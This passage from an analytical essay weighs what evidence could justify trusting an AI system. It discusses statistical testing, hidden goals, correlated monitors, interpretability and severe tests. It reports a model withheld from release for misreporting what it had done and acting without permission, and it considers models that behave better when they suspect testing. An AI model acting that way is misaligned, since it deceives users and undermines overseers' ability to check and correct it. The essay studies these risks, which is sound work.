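*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step holds because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. So after 300 tasks without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, we need about three million tasks without a failure. If one failure occurs, we need about 4.7 million tasks.

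A human bookkeeper who wrote 10,000 letters a year would take 300 years to provide this evidence. Many copies of a program could do it much sooner, but published tests are often far smaller. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence of improvement, but even a perfect record on 54,000 tasks would only have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 18,000.

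The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the program will do later. Suppose the program passes three million tests, but one in 10,000 real tasks is of a kind that never came up in testing, and the program fails half of those. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit calculated from the tests. More tests of the old kind would lower that limit without changing the real failure rate.

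Three million tests also aren't always independent. A tester might write 3,000 situations and produce 1,000 variations of each by changing names and amounts. If results within a situation have a correlation of just 0.1, a standard adjustment is to divide the number of tests by 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101. The tests are then equivalent to roughly 30,000 independent ones, enough to put an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the failure rate.

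Copies of one model share their errors too. If 1,000 firms each hire a bookkeeper and 1 per cent of bookkeepers are dishonest, about ten firms will have trouble. If all 1,000 firms use the same model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it has a hidden goal, the expected number of firms in trouble is still ten. But most likely none will have trouble, and if one does, all 1,000 may have it on the same day. An insurer or a banking system can survive trouble at ten firms far more easily than trouble at 1,000 firms at once.

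### Behaviour nobody has seen

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises an objection in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), which explains Dennett's view to AI researchers. He is concerned about failures that no ordinary test would include. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction expect a system to do something after its release that it has never done before. They usually explain this by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal.

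Shah points out that this answer loses its force if having a goal only means that we can predict the system by attributing one. Such predictions have so far succeeded in situations without a risk of extinction, so we need a reason to expect them to succeed when they predict extinction. Shah concludes that the argument needs other support, such as the details of the system's mechanism, trends in experiments, or an analysis of the kinds of solutions training tends to find.

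jbkjr replies that we can ask more of an attribution. It should predict what the system will do in new situations, and an attribution is most likely to manage that if it mirrors whatever actually causes the behaviour. This requires further assumptions about how the system works, but they add to the intentional stance and don't replace it. Shah agreed. So the two differ little in practice, and both leave an interpretationist needing to know something about the inside.

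Shah aimed his objection at an argument that AI is dangerous, but it applies equally to an argument that AI is safe. A firm may say that the program wants to pay only what people owe, and so wouldn't empty the account even if it had the chance. This claim also extends a pattern from cases people have seen to one they haven't. Another commenter, Chris Leong, mentions a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Someone who didn't know about the magnet might predict the ball's movements very well by supposing that it wanted to reach certain places. Those predictions would fail as soon as someone removed the magnet, and no one could have foreseen the failure from the ball's earlier movements.

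People can predict one another in new situations. Dennett could say what would happen if a secretary of state confessed to spying, though none had. But he was relying on people's shared evolution, similar minds, social training and ability to question one another, which AI systems share only in part. Even predictions about people can fail when they matter most, as Brown's and Jones's readings of Ella showed.

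### People in dangerous jobs

A defender of step 6 can fairly object that no human has ever met the one-in-a-million standard. Pilots don't make three million test flights before they carry passengers. Voters choose presidents without having seen them respond to a nuclear attack. People are barely better than chance at detecting lies, yet they let strangers operate on them. Accepting imperfect readings of surgeons while demanding near certainty about a bookkeeping program looks like a double standard.

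The program even has some advantages. Testers can put the same model through a situation thousands of times, including one that would be illegal or cruel to stage for a person. Its weights stay the same unless someone changes them. If testers find a fault, the developer may be able to correct it in every copy.

However, safety in dangerous jobs doesn't depend mainly on reading people correctly. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on the plane. He had hidden from his employer that doctors had judged him unfit to work. Within days, European regulators recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, which would help even if no one got better at recognising suicidal pilots. The case also shows how checks can go wrong, since the door that kept the captain out had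 been reinforced to stop hijackers.

Bookkeepers work under similar checks, such as spending limits, audits and second signatures. Suppose a firm wrongly judges one in every 100 bookkeepers it hires to be honest, and a dishonest one could take £1 million. The expected loss is £10,000 per hire. If a spending limit and a monthly audit prevent anyone from taking more than £500, the expected loss falls to £5. The checks make the firm's judgement of people good enough without improving it.

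So the best argument for step 6 is that firms can apply the same kind of checks to AI systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection. Researchers keep models in closed test environments, test and monitor them when the company's own staff use them, and add further safeguards when outside customers do. In the bookkeeping firm, the program might prepare payments that only a person could release.

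The cheapest second signatory would be another copy of the program, but this is a much weaker check than it seems. If each signatory wrongly approves a share *p* of bad payments, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, both approve a bad payment with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 1 per cent, this gives:

| Correlation between their mistakes | Bad payments that both approve |
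|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Two people who trained at the same firm also share some blind spots, so their correlation won't be zero. Two copies of an AI system with the same weights and instructions are likely to be much closer to the bottom row.

Checks on a system also weaken as it becomes more capable than the people checking it. An auditor can catch a dishonest bookkeeper because he understands the books about as well as she does. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Where that gap is wide, more depends on having read the system's goals correctly, and the comparison with surgeons and pilots is less reassuring.

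### A log of beliefs and goals

Better evidence might come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what an AI system does in terms of its internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this research should aim to find beliefs and goals as well as concepts. Knowing that a system's concepts of killing and of humans are active isn't enough, because the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a certain group being refused loans might believe that this happens or might be trying to make it happen.

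The ideal would be a "thought log", a running record of the system's beliefs and goals. In Chalmers's example, the log of a chess program lists the goal of winning, an 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A log for the bookkeeping program might contain the goal that Ben repay Carl and the belief that Ben has moved house. If it also contained the goal of sending the money to a third account, the firm could act before any money was sent. Chalmers thinks that at least partial logs should be possible, because researchers can know nearly every computational fact about a program, though they will never know every physical fact about a human bookkeeper.

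He admits that existing methods fall short. Causal tracing, for example, locates the part of a network that matters most for a particular fact. Researchers used it to change a model's "belief" about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit worked in only one direction, which is discouraging if the method is needed to show who repays whom.

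Probes are small programs that learn to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity, using examples where researchers already know the answer. Such examples are easy to produce for a board game but hard to produce for most other subjects. Each proposition also usually needs its own probe. Jiahai Feng and his colleagues reduced this problem by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together, the three could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy."

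This method depends on the model having reusable parts. For the bookkeeper with 20 clients and five relations, 25 probes and a way of detecting roles could cover all 1,900 goals, whereas a system that stored every goal separately would need 1,900 probes. Chalmers says that propositional interpretability doesn't require a language of thought, and that seems right in principle, but systematic structure would make this kind of evidence far easier to collect.

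Another method, the sparse autoencoder, represents a model's activity using a very large number of units, few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder applied to Claude 3 Sonnet used 34 million units, with about 100 active at any time. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, but also to some other bridges. These units mostly correspond to concepts, so they could show that the program was representing Ben, Carl and repayment without showing who was to pay. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it can misdescribe or omit what produced the answer.

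Causal tracing and probes have found states that resemble beliefs, but goals remain the largest gap. Chalmers suggests that researchers could perhaps extend causal tracing to goals by using sentences in which a model states its goal, but he sees no obvious way to extend probes. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need many examples in which they already knew the model's goal, which is what the probe is meant to detect. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

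### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede think that internal methods are too fragile to answer such questions unless researchers first study behaviour across many contexts. One early truth probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negative ones. Later probes have overcome much of this problem. A more basic problem is that a probe may show that a model treats "Ben owes Carl £200" as true without showing whether the model believes it or merely accepts it to write a letter. To find out, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and watch what the model does.

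They take a lesson from research on electric fish, which locate things in the dark by sensing distortions in an electrical field. Scientists first studied how the fish reacted to signals that covered the whole body. They realised only when they watched the fish hunt that such signals mostly came from other fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

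People can also interpret the same inner pattern in opposite ways. While writing a couplet, a version of Claude planned to end a line with one rhyming word, but an alternative word kept influencing what it wrote. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model lacked the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and choose a first plan that leaves the backup available.

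They recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A test of a hypothesis is severe if a system would almost certainly fail it when the hypothesis is false. Testers should vary the model's training, its prompts, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. To be severe, a test of the bookkeeping program's honesty would need to offer a real opportunity to steal and no sign that anyone was watching.

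Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they regard the slow progress this implies as an advantage. This is sensible for a firm that can extend the program's powers one step at a time, but it doesn't answer Shah, because nobody can safely stage the situation he worries about. Their argument shows that we need behaviour to interpret an inner pattern, but not that we can do without inner evidence where no behaviour is available.

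### Failing a test and passing one

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

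OpenAI could reach this decision without knowing what the model wanted. If the bookkeeping program tells Carl that it has written to Ben when it hasn't, it may be concealing a plan, or it may have learned that reports of finished work earn good scores. In either case, the firm shouldn't trust it with Carl's money. The firm would need to know much more to clear the program, because that would mean ruling out every serious failure in every situation the program might meet.

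Bad behaviour can also change the probability of a hidden goal by more than good behaviour does. Suppose that 5 per cent of models have a dangerous hidden goal, and that in a certain test these models lie 10 per cent of the time and other models 1 per cent. One lie raises the chance that a model has such a goal from 5 to 34 per cent, while one honest answer lowers it only to 4.6 per cent. Thirty independent honest answers would lower it to 0.3 per cent, so evidence from good behaviour does accumulate, provided that models with hidden goals don't take more care when they suspect a test.

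This asymmetry depends on the test. If 99 per cent of dangerous models failed a severe test, and half of the harmless ones also failed through clumsiness, failing would raise the chance of a hidden goal only from 5 to 9 per cent, while passing would reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Behaviour could be quite good evidence that a system has no hidden goal if such tests existed, but it is hard to build one for a system that may recognise it.

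The two mistakes also have different consequences. A company that wrongly shelves a model loses money and time, and its customers go without something useful, but it can release the model later. If it wrongly releases a model, it can't always undo what the model has done. It therefore makes sense to require weaker evidence for shelving a model than for releasing one.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue certain kinds of advanced training. Ideally these documents would be "safety cases", the structured, evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aircraft or nuclear power.

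According to Zeff, the company planned to work on making its future models safer and expected them to be more capable. If a developer keeps adjusting models until one passes, a pass becomes weaker evidence. If each unsafe model had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, at least one of ten would pass about 65 per cent of the time. Tests the developer hasn't seen would help, and so would testers who don't work for it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would independently assess its models' alignment and the systems that monitor them.
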